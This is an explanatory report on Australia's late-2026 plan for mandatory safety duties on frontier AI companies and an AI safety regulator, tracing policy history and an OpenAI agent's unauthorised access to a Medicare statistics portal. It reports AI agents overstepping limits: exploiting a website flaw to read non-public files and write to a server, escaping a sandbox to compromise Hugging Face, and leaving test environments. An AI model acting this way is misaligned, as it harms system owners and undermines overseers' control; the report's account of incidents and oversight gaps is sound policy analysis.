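# Australia's plan for mandatory AI safeguards and an AI safety regulator (November 2026)

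## What did Australia announce on 10 November 2026?

On Tuesday 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced in Canberra that his Labor government proposes to place legal safety and security duties on the companies that develop the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI) models, and to create a regulator that can penalise companies for breaching them. The proposal is not yet law. Before the announcement, Australia had relied on voluntary guidance for AI developers and general laws such as those on privacy and consumer protection.

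A security breach prompted the announcement. In June 2026 an AI agent from OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government website that publishes statistics on health spending (Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme). Albanese disclosed the breach in New York on 24 September. In the transcript *Press conference* (Prime Minister of Australia, 2026), he said the agent had reached "both public and non-public files" and that officials did not believe it had obtained personal information. That month the government commissioned a rapid review of its arrangements for handling such incidents.

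The government issued two media releases on 10 November. *New Australian AI safety and security protections* covers the new duties and the regulator, and *Strengthening Australia against AI-driven cyber incidents* covers the rapid review.

Albanese told reporters that legislation would set safety and security standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia and establish a "targeted" regulator able to enforce significant penalties, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) lists six duties in the plan. Companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, manage serious risks from their models, permit independent evaluations, report incidents quickly, publish safety and security frameworks, and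 comply with the standards as they change with the technology. The government has not said how large the penalties would be.

On the second, the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them, though accepting some of them commits it only to consider a measure. *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), recommends third that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". That wording hardly matters for incident reporting, because the six duties already include it. It matters a good deal for criminal law, where the review proposed that the government examine changes such as an offence for companies that fail to prevent a specified wrong. The six duties include no such offence, and the government has agreed only to examine the idea.

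### The vocabulary of the plan

An AI model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of data to produce text, computer code or other output. Frontier AI means the most capable models at a given time. The Protective Security Policy Framework, which contains the security rules for the government's own agencies, uses the term for "the most advanced, cutting-edge AI models available". The plan similarly defines a frontier AI company as a developer of the most technologically advanced models. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic are obvious candidates. It is less clear which other companies qualify, because the most capable models change every few months and neither definition includes a numerical threshold, such as the amount of computing power used to train a model, that a smaller developer could check itself against.

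An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task by taking many actions itself, rather than just replying to a question as a chatbot does. It might open a website, read what it finds, write and run some code, and use the result to decide what to try next, without a person approving each step. The OpenAI agent in the Medicare case was researching public spending on medicines when it got around the website's blocks, EconoTimes reported.

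That detour is an example of what officials call misaligned behaviour, in which an AI system acts in a way its developer or user did not intend. Unlike when a criminal uses AI to break into a computer, there may be no attacker, which is a problem for the government because its defences assume one. PM&C's reviewers concluded that existing procedures suit malicious cyber activity well but do not equip officials to recognise a novel incident like the June breach.

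Albanese spoke only of "significant" penalties. *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers* (Mills, 2026), an article for a small AI news site, calls them civil penalties and adds that the government has yet to specify them. A court can order a company to pay a civil penalty for breaking a rule without convicting it of a crime. Usually a regulator brings the case and must prove the breach on the balance of probabilities (more likely than not) instead of beyond reasonable doubt. Australia already uses civil penalties widely, including in competition, privacy and online safety law.

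### Who does what in government

Five existing bodies come up repeatedly in the documents, and their roles are easy to mix up.

- Services Australia delivers welfare payments and Medicare benefits. It also runs the Medicare statistics portal, so it was the agency on the receiving end of the breach.
- The Office of AI is a unit inside PM&C. Its job, in the summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), is to coordinate the design of the new AI standards and to bring together AI work from across the government.
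- The Australian AI Safety Institute evaluates emerging AI capabilities, shares what it learns and supports action on the risks, as Ayres and Charlton, in *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, explained when they set it up. It tests and advises. It cannot penalise anyone.
- The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) gathers foreign intelligence from electronic communications and defends Australian networks, partly through its Australian Cyber Security Centre. It helped with the forensic investigation of the breach.
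- The National Cyber Security Coordinator is a senior official who coordinates the response to major cyber incidents across government. The reviewers wanted technical agencies to share information with the Coordinator faster than they did in this case.

None of these bodies can fine a company for an unsafe AI model. The AI safety regulator would have that power, and the government expects it to work with the Australian AI Safety Institute. The plan does not specify what else the regulator could do, or whether it would be a new agency or part of an existing one.

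### Legal status and timetable

The prime minister's announcement created no new legal duties for frontier AI companies. Their obligations in Australia will stay the same until Parliament passes an Act.

An Act begins as a bill, which government lawyers draft and a minister introduces in one of Parliament's two houses, usually the House of Representatives. Members debate the bill and vote on it in principle, go through it in detail and perhaps amend it, then vote again. The Senate goes through the same stages, often after one of its committees has taken evidence from companies and the public. Both houses must agree on an identical text. The bill becomes an Act when the Governor-General, who represents the King, gives royal assent. Its duties begin on the date the Act names, or 28 days after assent if it names none. Labor has a majority in the House but not in the Senate, so it will need votes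 from at least one other party or from independents, who may want amendments in return.

In a July speech at the University of Sydney, Albanese said he expected to introduce legislation for national AI standards in early 2027, according to the Australian Computer Society's *Govt to introduce AI data centre laws in policy pivot*. On the day of the November announcement, EconoTimes reported that the government had set no date for introducing the bill. Two weeks later, *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, by the business adviser Neely (2026), still gave early 2027 as the government's intention. It is reasonable to assume that the safety duties and the regulator will be introduced with the rest of the standards, but Albanese's July estimate was for the standards as a whole.

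The AI bill's duties could take more than a year to apply after it is introduced. Parliament passed Australia's ban on social media accounts for children under 16 in little more than a week in November 2024, which is very fast, but the ban took effect more than a year later, in December 2025. If the AI bill followed a similar course, companies would face their first enforceable duties some time in 2028.

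Several headlines wrongly suggested that the obligations were already law or that the regulator was already operating. Mills's article of 21 November was headlined "Australia Legislates Six AI Safety Obligations for Frontier Developers", but its text correctly put the legislation in early 2027. White's news item for the privacy professionals' association IAPP was titled *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, but her first sentence said that the government had "announced plans".

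No bill or exposure draft (a draft published for comment before a bill is introduced) appears to have followed by early December. PM&C had published a consultation paper, *Getting it right* (2026), in September, before the plan was announced. It seeks views on requirements for large data centres and conditions for AI training. International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026) listed frontier model safety among the consultation's subjects, and Neely notes that the proposed conditions on frontier AI training include incident reporting. But those conditions would apply to companies that train models in Australia, while the November duties, as Albanese described them to reporters, would cover all frontier AI companies operating there. A company can sell Australians a model that it trained overseas, so responses to the September paper addressed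 a narrower proposal than the November plan. The government has said that it will consult further before giving more detail.

Other measures are moving at the same time, on separate tracks. The table gives the position of each in early December 2026.

| Measure | Position |
|---|---|
| Six safety and security duties for frontier AI companies | Promised on 10 November; bill still to come |
| AI safety regulator | Promised on 10 November; Parliament would have to create it |
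| "Failure to prevent" offence | Government has agreed to examine it |
| Requirements for data centres of 30 megawatts or more | Proposed in the September consultation paper |
| Digital duty of care for online services | Draft bill released |
| Disclosure of automated decisions in privacy policies | Already law; applies from 10 December 2026 |

The rule in the last row is the most likely to cause confusion, because its date is close to the announcement and it also concerns AI. Neely explains that this rule requires organisations covered by the Privacy Act to disclose in their privacy policies that they use software to make decisions that could significantly affect a person, or to do a large part of the work behind such decisions. The rule comes from 2024 privacy legislation and is not specific to frontier AI companies. It would apply to a bank or insurer that uses quite ordinary software.

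A temporary parliamentary committee with members from both houses, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, was also studying the subject and was due to report by 30 November. Its recommendations would not bind the government but could influence the bill's text and its support in the Senate.

### The government's reasons

Albanese presented the plan as a way to get more out of AI. He said on 10 November that AI offers "generational opportunities", provided that "we shape AI rather than AI shape us". EconoTimes summarised the plan's stated aims as building public trust and attracting investment, followed by gains in productivity, economic resilience and health care.

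Safety is the more obvious reason, and the timing helped. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) put the announcement in the context of a run of hacking incidents involving companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, ASD had called AI an "unprecedented" threat in the hands of hackers and foreign governments. It had issued more than 4,400 warnings in a year, a rise of 80 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *Australia warns of ‘unprecedented’ AI threat* (2026). Those figures concern attacks by people, though, while the plan's duties fall on the companies that make the models. Such duties might make a model harder to misuse, but they would do little to protect an old government server with a known flaw.

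The rapid review gives a more exact argument for regulating the developers. AI companies know far more than anyone else about what their models can do and how they behave, so the government depends on them for information. Meanwhile, competition rewards the companies for building more capable systems quickly. The reviewers concluded that "regulation should create equally strong incentives for safety", with real consequences for harmful conduct. The June breach fits this standard case for regulation well, because the government learned of the incident from OpenAI, and the reviewers judged the timing and manner of that disclosure inadequate.

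The claim about investment is harder to assess. Rules usually cost companies money, and the government has published no estimate of what these would cost. It probably expects them to help investment by increasing public trust in AI. Australia wants large data centres, which PM&C describes in its consultation paper as essential to national security and business productivity, but it wants to avoid higher energy bills, strained water supplies and local opposition. People who distrust AI have one more reason to oppose a data centre near them. Clear national rules might also suit investors who would otherwise have to guess what the government will do next. But a company that dislikes the duties could withhold its newest model from a market of Australia's size, or build its data centre in another country.

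The reviewers also advised the government to keep encouraging frontier AI companies to set up research, training and safety work in Australia, expressly to gain leverage over them. Albanese had raised a similar concern in July, when he warned against "subcontracting our national sovereignty and security to the control of foreign monopolies". *AI in Australia's interests*, a government media release by Albanese, Ayres and Charlton at the time, promised a framework to "capture the opportunity, share the benefits and keep Australians safe".

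## How did Australia move from voluntary guidance to mandatory rules?

In September 2024, the Albanese government proposed mandatory AI rules that were much broader than its November 2026 plan. It dropped them fifteen months later. In July 2026 it returned to compulsory rules, mainly for data centres, and over the following months it turned to the safety of AI models.

### The 2024 guardrails

On 5 September 2024 the federal industry department published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard and a proposals paper. The standard took effect immediately and contained ten "guardrails", or safe practices for organisations that develop or use AI. In the proposals paper, the department asked how the government might make ten very similar guardrails compulsory for AI in high-risk settings. Newcomb, Horder and colleagues (2024) explained in *Australian Government proposes package of AI reforms* that the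 compulsory guardrails would cover organisations that develop or deploy high-risk AI, whereas organisations could apply the voluntary ones at any level of risk.

The proposed guardrails would have required those organisations to:

1. set up and publish a process that makes someone accountable for the AI;
2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. protect AI systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
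4. test models and systems, and monitor them once in use;
5. make sure a human can oversee the system and step in;
6. tell people when they are dealing with AI, or when AI helps to make a decision about them;
7. give the people affected a way to challenge the outcome;
8. share information about risks with other companies in the supply chain;
9. keep records that let outsiders check compliance;
10. complete an assessment certifying that the system meets the guardrails.

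The voluntary standard differed mainly in the tenth item, which asked organisations to consult the people their systems affect.

*Responsible use of AI* (Robinson and Dawson, 2024) pointed out that the aim was to prevent harm before people come into contact with a system. A recruitment company that used AI to rank job applicants, for example, would have had to test the software first, tell applicants about it and let them dispute the result. Under discrimination law alone, applicants can complain only after they are rejected, and may never learn that software played a part.

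The proposals paper defined high risk in two ways. A particular use of AI would qualify if it could do serious enough harm to people's rights, health, safety or legal position, to groups, or to society more widely. General-purpose models, which people can adapt to many tasks, would qualify however they were used, because nobody can foresee all their uses. The 2024 proposal therefore already covered companies such as OpenAI and a great many others. In *Mandatory Guardrails*, the charity Good Ancestors welcomed the paper as more mature than the government's earlier work, partly because it acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm.

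In *The Albanese Government acts to make AI safer*, Ed Husic (2024), the minister responsible, listed three ways to make the guardrails law. Parliament could write them into existing laws where needed, which would leave each regulator in charge of its own sector. It could pass a framework law with common definitions and amend other laws to match. Or it could pass a single AI Act for the whole economy, which would be the simplest for companies to find and read but might duplicate rules that banks, hospitals and others already follow.

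Husic said that Australians had asked for stronger regulation and businesses had asked for clarity. He argued that people needed to use AI more, and that "to do that we need to build trust". The Australian Information Industry Association, which had taken part in the government's expert group, urged the government to adopt the guardrails before the next election (AIIA, 2024). That November a Senate committee went further and asked for a dedicated law on high-risk AI. According to iTnews' *Gov should regulate 'high-risk' uses of AI, inquiry finds*, the committee wanted the law to cover general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT.

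None of this was legally binding. The consultation closed on 4 October 2024 after four weeks, and Labor won the May 2025 election without having introduced a bill. Husic left the ministry that month, and Tim Ayres took over the industry portfolio. The government had abandoned the guardrails by the time it tabled its response to the Senate committee (Australian Government, 2026) on 1 April 2026, about sixteen months after the committee's final report.

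### The case against a new law

The most influential argument against the guardrails came from the Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic reform. Its interim report of August 2025 recommended AI-specific regulation only as a last resort, where existing rules "cannot be sufficiently adapted to handle the issue" and technology-neutral rules are not feasible (both conditions are reproduced by the legal blog barnoldlaw, 2025). Technology-neutral rules apply to conduct whatever tool someone uses, so a ban on misleading customers covers both brochures and chatbots. The Commission wanted the government to look for gaps in existing law first, and to pause the guardrails until that review was complete.

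The Productivity Commission estimated that AI could add $116 billion to the economy and 4.3 per cent to labour productivity over a decade, according to Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort*. In the Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology*, Commissioner Stephen King warned that economy-wide rules aimed at AI could make Australia "fall behind the curve". The case against the guardrails depends on how much of the economic gain they would have prevented, which the $116 billion estimate does not measure. The Commission also called AI's full effects on productivity uncertain.

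Gradient Institute (2025), an AI safety research organisation, objected that the Commission's recommendations on AI "are not about AI". It wrote that proportionate rules, gap analyses and technology neutrality are standard principles of Australian regulation and would suit almost any subject. That complaint is fair, though a generic principle can still be right. The Policymaker's *Making AI safe, responsible and productive for Australia* accepted that gap analyses were important but made the more practical objection that waiting for them could expose people to significant harm.

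### The National AI Plan

The government largely sided with the Commission. On 2 December 2025 it published the National AI Plan, and Ayres and Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for technology, confirmed that existing laws would remain the basis for dealing with AI risks. MLex's *Australia won't get standalone AI laws, government confirms* (2025) described this as maintaining a light touch.

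The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's chapter on risk, gives the reasons. Most existing laws are technology-neutral and already apply to AI. Regulators know their own sectors, so they are best placed to judge how AI might do harm there. The government can write targeted laws for specific problems, as it did when it made sharing non-consensual sexual deepfakes a crime. The chapter also cites a Treasury review, which found that consumers have the same protections when they buy AI products as when they buy anything else. Businesses would get certainty, and Australia's rules would conflict less with those of other countries.

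Critics thought investment was the main reason for the decision. Three legal academics, Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025), called it a "major reversal" but said that avoiding big legal changes made sense given the plan's primary goal. Greens senator David Shoebridge said that Australians deserved real protections, "not glib assurances", as quoted in Australian Mining Review's *Federal Government’s AI plan ‘abandons’ safety guardrails*. Other legal experts, in IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan*, worried most about automated decisions in high-stakes settings. Lawyers also noted, in Lander & Rogers' *National AI Plan*, that the new approach did not follow the European Union's AI Act as the 2024 proposal broadly had.

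The two sides disagreed more about when the law should act than about which harms matter. Consumer and discrimination laws can punish a company that causes harm with AI, which gives it a reason to be careful, but they do not generally require it to test a model beforehand or show anyone the results. Relying on these laws may be good enough for a faulty shopping assistant, but it works less well for harms that no court could undo, such as a large-scale cyberattack.

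The plan left room for the government to change its mind. The government promised "decisive action" where necessary "as new technologies and frontier AI systems emerge", and said it "will not hesitate to intervene" if more regulation proved necessary. The plan was less ambitious about emergencies. Existing crisis procedures would continue to guide the response to a major AI incident, and the government would "consider" how they dealt with AI harms. Less than a year later, the rapid review found those procedures poorly suited to the Medicare breach.

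### The AI Safety Institute

The government planned to use the Australian AI Safety Institute to keep existing laws up to date. Ayres and Charlton had announced the institute on 25 November 2025, a week before the plan, and the government gave it A$29.9 million to start work in early 2026. It would study what the plan calls upstream risks, which come from a model's capabilities and how a company builds and trains it, and downstream harms, which people suffer when someone uses the system. Existing regulators would tell the institute about gaps in their laws, and it would advise ministers on what to do.

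That advice could lead to new duties for AI companies. Charlton said in The QLDR's *National AI safety hub to manage risks, deliver rewards* that it would help identify future risks so the government could respond with suitable protections.

The institute started slowly. *Australia's official plan for AI safety* (Bello y Villarino and Fraser, 2026) reported that it was still recruiting in March 2026, and that the government had scrapped its own proposal for an advisory body of AI experts. By July the institute had a general manager and had begun testing frontier systems. It had also arranged research with CSIRO, the national science agency, on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend), and finished a project with the Gradient Institute on the risks when several AI agents interact.

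### What "mandatory" meant in July 2026

The government's return to compulsory rules began with AI infrastructure. In March 2026 it published a set of expectations, which were not legally binding, for companies that develop data centres and other AI infrastructure. In a speech at the University of Sydney on 15 July, Albanese said that new Australian Standards for AI would bring these expectations into one regulatory framework, "clear, consistent and mandatory".

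Albanese had a practical reason to start with data centres. AI needs land, electricity and computing power, so a country with plenty of space and sunlight has something to bargain with. A government can set conditions before a company builds a data centre, but it has much less leverage afterwards. Albanese said Australia could not let companies build "whatever they want, wherever they want" and then try to reopen negotiations. He compared this with social media, where he thought governments had waited too long to act.

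Under the proposed standards, operators of large data centres would have to:

- underwrite new power supply and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out;
- pay their full share of the cost of connecting to the grid;
- minimise water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure;
- follow rules on where they can build.

Albanese also promised that the law would let Australian writers, musicians, artists and journalists control whether AI companies train on their work, and at what price. This partly continued earlier policy, since the December plan had already ruled out a text and data mining exception, which would have let developers copy works for training without permission.

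Model safety got much less attention. In their July media release, Albanese and colleagues listed "safety" among the requirements that the standards would make easier to verify, but did not say what a developer would have to do. The new Office of AI had a similar focus. Its description in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* (2026) covers data centres, energy, water and copyright, as well as the aim to "unlock AI training in Australia". In the speech, Albanese said the government did not aim to legislate for every possible risk, because that could drive investment away.

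The ministers' safety priorities followed on Monday 20 July. Rowland, Wells and colleagues, in *AI Consumer safety priorities*, set out five:

- legislate a digital duty of care, which would make AI companies design their products for safety and deal with potential harms in advance;
- consult on a second round of privacy reforms;
- pursue AI safety at work through an existing forum of government, employers and unions;
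- examine consumer law on risks such as surveillance pricing (using personal data to charge different customers different prices) and AI agents that shop for people;
- develop a framework for automated decisions by federal agencies.

The duty of care was the only item on the ministers' list that came with a commitment to put new obligations on AI companies. The other items were promises to consult, examine or develop something. The ministers said the list was not exhaustive, but it contained nothing on securing frontier models during development or reporting incidents to the government.

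Lawyers at White & Case, in *Australian AI Update* (2026), read the July speech as a change of course. Fraser (2026), one of the academics who in March had criticised the plan's thin treatment of safety, welcomed the renewed energy. The Lowy Institute's *The prime minister has opened the right AI debate* gave the clearest account of what was missing. It praised Albanese's defence of artists but argued that the standards "must also deal with the systems themselves", especially in areas such as government decisions, health, justice and defence. That criticism is sound, because a company could have met every data centre requirement Albanese described in July and still run an unsafe model.

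National Cabinet (2026), in which the prime minister meets the state and territory leaders, kept to the same subjects on 26 August, when it agreed to develop mandatory standards for data centres' energy, water and land use. The agreement required a concession to Queensland and the Northern Territory, which did not want to make data centres use renewable energy. Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan* reported that the federal rules would not force them to.

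The leaders' statement also mentioned "conditions associated with delivering AI training". In *Nine governments, one rulebook*, Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026) could not tell what this meant, but they advised technology companies to watch it because it might extend the framework beyond physical infrastructure. The September consultation paper did extend the framework in this way, with conditions on frontier training.

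### Was November a reversal?

In the National AI Plan of December 2025, the government relied on existing laws and regulators. It now proposes duties written specifically for AI developers and a new regulator to enforce them.

The move to mandatory rules began months before November, and before the government knew about the breach. Albanese promised mandatory standards on 15 July, about four weeks after the OpenAI agent got into the Medicare statistics portal but almost two months before OpenAI told the government. The parliamentary committee on AI dates from 20 August, also before OpenAI's disclosure. In *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push*, Pearlman (2026) rightly treats the breach as adding to an existing effort. When the government announced the new duties, it placed them within the standards it had already promised, according to Information Age's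 *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

The breach probably changed the purpose of the standards. When Albanese disclosed it, he called it "a clear illustration" of why Australia needed them, according to the Prime Minister of Australia transcript. It was a weak argument for the July version, because rules on power, water and copyright would not have stopped an agent from getting around a website's blocks. It was a much better argument for regulating the agent's developer. Albanese said the same day that lessons from the incident would inform the legislation, and the six duties followed seven weeks later. It is hard to know how much would have happened without the breach, given the wider run of AI-related hacking that autumn and the training conditions already under discussion.

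The November duties on frontier developers might be consistent with the Productivity Commission's advice to use AI-specific rules only as a last resort. Existing law already covers a bank that uses AI to refuse a loan, but no Australian regulator is responsible for checking how an American company secures a model while developing it, and a technology-neutral rule on that subject would be difficult to write.

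The November 2026 plan and the 2024 guardrails overlap on risk management, security and testing, and both would apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The two proposals differ in most other ways.

| | 2024 guardrails | November 2026 duties |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have to comply | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Frontier AI companies |
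| What brings a company under the rules | The harm its use of AI could do, or the range of tasks its model can perform | How advanced its models are |
| Rights for people affected by AI decisions | Notice, human oversight and a way to challenge the outcome | None announced |
| Reporting incidents to the government | No guardrail specifically on this | Rapid reporting |
| Who would enforce the rules | Undecided | A new AI safety regulator |

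The 2024 guardrails might not have covered the June breach, because OpenAI's researchers were using an internal model and the guardrails focused on systems that people would use or that would make decisions about them. The November duties fit the breach better because they apply during development as well as deployment.

For most other uses of AI, the new plan requires less than the 2024 proposal did. Under that proposal, a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to see first would have had to test the system, keep a human in charge and give patients a way to challenge the outcome. The November duties would apply to the company that built the underlying model, if the model were advanced enough. The hospital would remain under the same health, privacy and discrimination laws that the government chose to rely on in December 2025.

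## What did the OpenAI agent do, and how did the government find out?

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was running internally broke into the Medicare statistics portal while researching medical spending. OpenAI found the breach in August and emailed Services Australia about it in September. Much of the detail became public only on 23 November, when Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages in Parliament after a request from Senator Fatima Payman.

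### What the agent did

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline based on those documents. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public medical data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW), a government statistics agency. It then found a weakness in the Medicare statistics portal that let it in without an account or password.

Anyone can download the portal's published figures, but the agent also reached material that Services Australia had not published. OpenAI later told the agency that its model had read parts of the website's internal program files and settings and obtained a list of files. The model had also created a small test file on the server and read it back. That file was probably harmless, but an intruder who can write to a server may be able to change what is on it.

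OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had reached patient records, personal information or credentials such as passwords, or that it had deleted data or kept a way back in. These findings deserve some caution because they come from the company that caused the breach. Albanese said in New York that the available evidence pointed to "no broader compromise" of Services Australia's network, according to the Prime Minister's transcript. The government's reviewers at PM&C later concluded that the breach was significant more for what it revealed about Australia's preparedness than for its immediate effects.

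Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, played down the breach more than the evidence allowed. In Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026), he called the impact "relatively minor" and said the data consisted of aggregated medical statistics. That fits what OpenAI reported about patients' data. But he also said the system "has not been in any way compromised", which is hard to reconcile with an outsider reading its program files and writing a file to its server.

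Information Age described the agent as an internal one without the safeguards typical of public models. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, says the company's models accessed Australian government websites without authorisation "during internal training and evaluation". In training, a developer gives a model many tasks and adjusts the model according to the results. In evaluation, the developer uses tasks to measure what the model can do. Developers sometimes leave out the usual restrictions at these stages, because the restrictions can hide a model's full abilities or are not yet finished. Leaving them out is reasonable inside a sealed test environment, but much riskier when the model can reach real websites.

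Reports date the breach to either 18 or 19 June because of the time difference between Australia and the United States. It happened between about 4 and 5 am on Friday 19 June in eastern Australia, which was late morning on Thursday 18 June in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Albanese used the American date, as does the *Government of Australia* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws together press reports, counts 84 days from the breach to OpenAI's email, but it uses the American date for the breach and the Australian date for the email. The gap was 83 days when both dates are Australian.

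### How OpenAI found the breach

OpenAI discovered the Medicare breach because it was investigating another one. On 21 July it disclosed that an AI agent had compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models and data. The law firm Sparke Helmore's *Autonomous AI and unauthorised access* explains that the agent had broken out of a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to stop a program from affecting anything outside it, and then reached the internet. The Medicare agent may not have needed to escape, because its task involved looking up public information and OpenAI had probably given it access to the web.

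The problems behind the Hugging Face case began earlier than the July disclosure suggested. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warning signs in the preceding weeks, when its models were exploiting security flaws and getting out of their test environments. The Medicare breach, a month before the July disclosure, would have been another warning if anyone at OpenAI had noticed it.

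After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI reviewed records of earlier training and evaluation for similar behaviour. Information Age reported that the review covered "billions" of runs (a run is one attempt by an agent at a task), and that OpenAI's security team had documented the Medicare breach by 12 August. On 11 August, ASD (2026) had warned organisations with websites that AI agents could find and use security flaws quickly and in large numbers. Nobody in the Australian government knew at the time that an agent had used such a flaw on a government website more than seven weeks earlier.

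OpenAI uses AI models to help search the records because people could not read billions of them. By early October it was spending more than US$500,000 a day on the search, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). The search used about 7,000 specialised chips and covered around 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data. By then, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

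A hundred organisations is very few compared with billions of runs. If one run in ten million led to an incident, every billion runs would produce a hundred incidents. Such a rare problem is hard to catch in testing, because a developer could watch a model complete a million tasks and see nothing wrong.

The reported number of affected Australian government sites grew in less than two weeks. On 24 September, Hollingworth (2026) reported in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* that the agent had potentially compromised three other government systems, and Bot Mutiny still gave a total of four on 3 October. On 6 October, Information Age reported that OpenAI had confirmed access to data in at least five federal and state government websites, including the Medicare statistics portal. That total counts sites where agents obtained data, so it would not include the failed attempt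 on the AIHW. OpenAI told the parliamentary committee that it had found no other Australian cases but would say so if it did.

### Who knew, and when

The table gives the main dates in Australian time. They come from Information Age's timeline, except for the dates of the notice to ASD and Services Australia's first contact with OpenAI, which Bot Mutiny takes from the Guardian.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days since the breach |
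|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August, at the latest | OpenAI's security team documents the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness and tell ASD | 88 |
| About 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 92 |
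| 22 September | Services Australia first contacts OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | Albanese tells the public | 97 |

Before the tabled documents appeared, OpenAI had said only that it made the discovery in mid-August. On either date, it waited about four weeks before telling Australia. OpenAI said it had meant to give agencies a detailed account once it finished investigating, and accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. That explanation is less persuasive because OpenAI then sent only five paragraphs, to an inbox that Services Australia keeps for the public to report security flaws, although it did offer a briefing and supporting evidence.

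In early September, after Reuters had reported on a separate "wiki incident", OpenAI acknowledged that its "misalignment disclosure practices need to expand" and said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. By then OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for about three weeks. Marles met the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier that month and later said that Altman had not mentioned the breach, according to Bot Mutiny, which cited the Guardian's reporting.

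The government then lost time too, because Services Australia didn't notice OpenAI's email for almost 36 hours. The email arrived at 2.42 am on a Thursday, and the cybersecurity team, which checked the inbox once a day, found it at 2.12 pm on Friday. After the weekend the team began to test whether the weakness was real, and Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, warned other technology executives of "a potential vulnerability". Staff were already working to fix the problem and strengthen the system. On Tuesday they confirmed the weakness with help from penetration testers, specialists who attack a system with its owner's permission to find its flaws.

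Those steps would have been sensible for an ordinary tip from the public, which may well be wrong, but OpenAI was reporting that its own model had already got in. Services Australia's staff seem to have concentrated on the flaw in their server, which they could fix. It took longer for anyone to recognise that an AI company's agent had broken into a government system without instructions to do so. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute learned of the breach nine days after the email. PM&C's reviewers concluded that uncertainty about how new the incident was had delayed consideration of it across government.

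Once the news reached senior levels, government staff worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. Albanese disclosed it in New York, where he was attending the United Nations General Assembly, on the evening of Wednesday 23 September (Thursday in Australia). He said OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the breach, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026), and he told Altman he was disappointed. Marles called the delay "utterly unacceptable" and said a government taskforce would examine whether the breach had been illegal.

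### OpenAI's apology and the October hearing

In its post of 28 September, OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for how it had responded. It called the breach "a new kind of cyber incident" and offered to work with Australia on practical ways for developers and governments to identify, disclose and respond to such behaviour by AI. The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026) reports that the company also promised an Australian task force to help prevent future attacks. By 29 September the government had ordered departments to urgently review the security of outdated computer systems, according to CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack* (2026).

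OpenAI and Anthropic declined to send executives to a Senate hearing on 1 October, citing short notice, and the hearing did not go ahead. SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to send its chief strategy officer to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence in Sydney. The officer, Jason Kwon, travelled from the United States and appeared on 6 October. Anthropic gave evidence the same day.

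Kwon told the committee that OpenAI's response "was not good enough". He said staff had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone, and the company had since learned that it was better to send partial information early. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* quotes him as saying that people at OpenAI chose the inbox because they saw "a technical situation" and wanted to reach their technical counterparts. In retrospect, he thought they should have gone directly to government officials.

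This account is plausible, because security researchers usually report a flaw to the technical team that can fix it, and they often check their findings first. But that practice is suited to outsiders who notice a weakness in someone else's system. In this case OpenAI's own model had used the flaw, and the Australian government needed to know about that as well as the flaw itself.

Kwon said that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", and he agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered it without OpenAI's email. Both points are uncomfortable for the government, since a fairly simple intrusion went unnoticed for almost three months and officials learned of it because a private company checked its own records and decided to tell them. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing a breach it might have been able to keep quiet.

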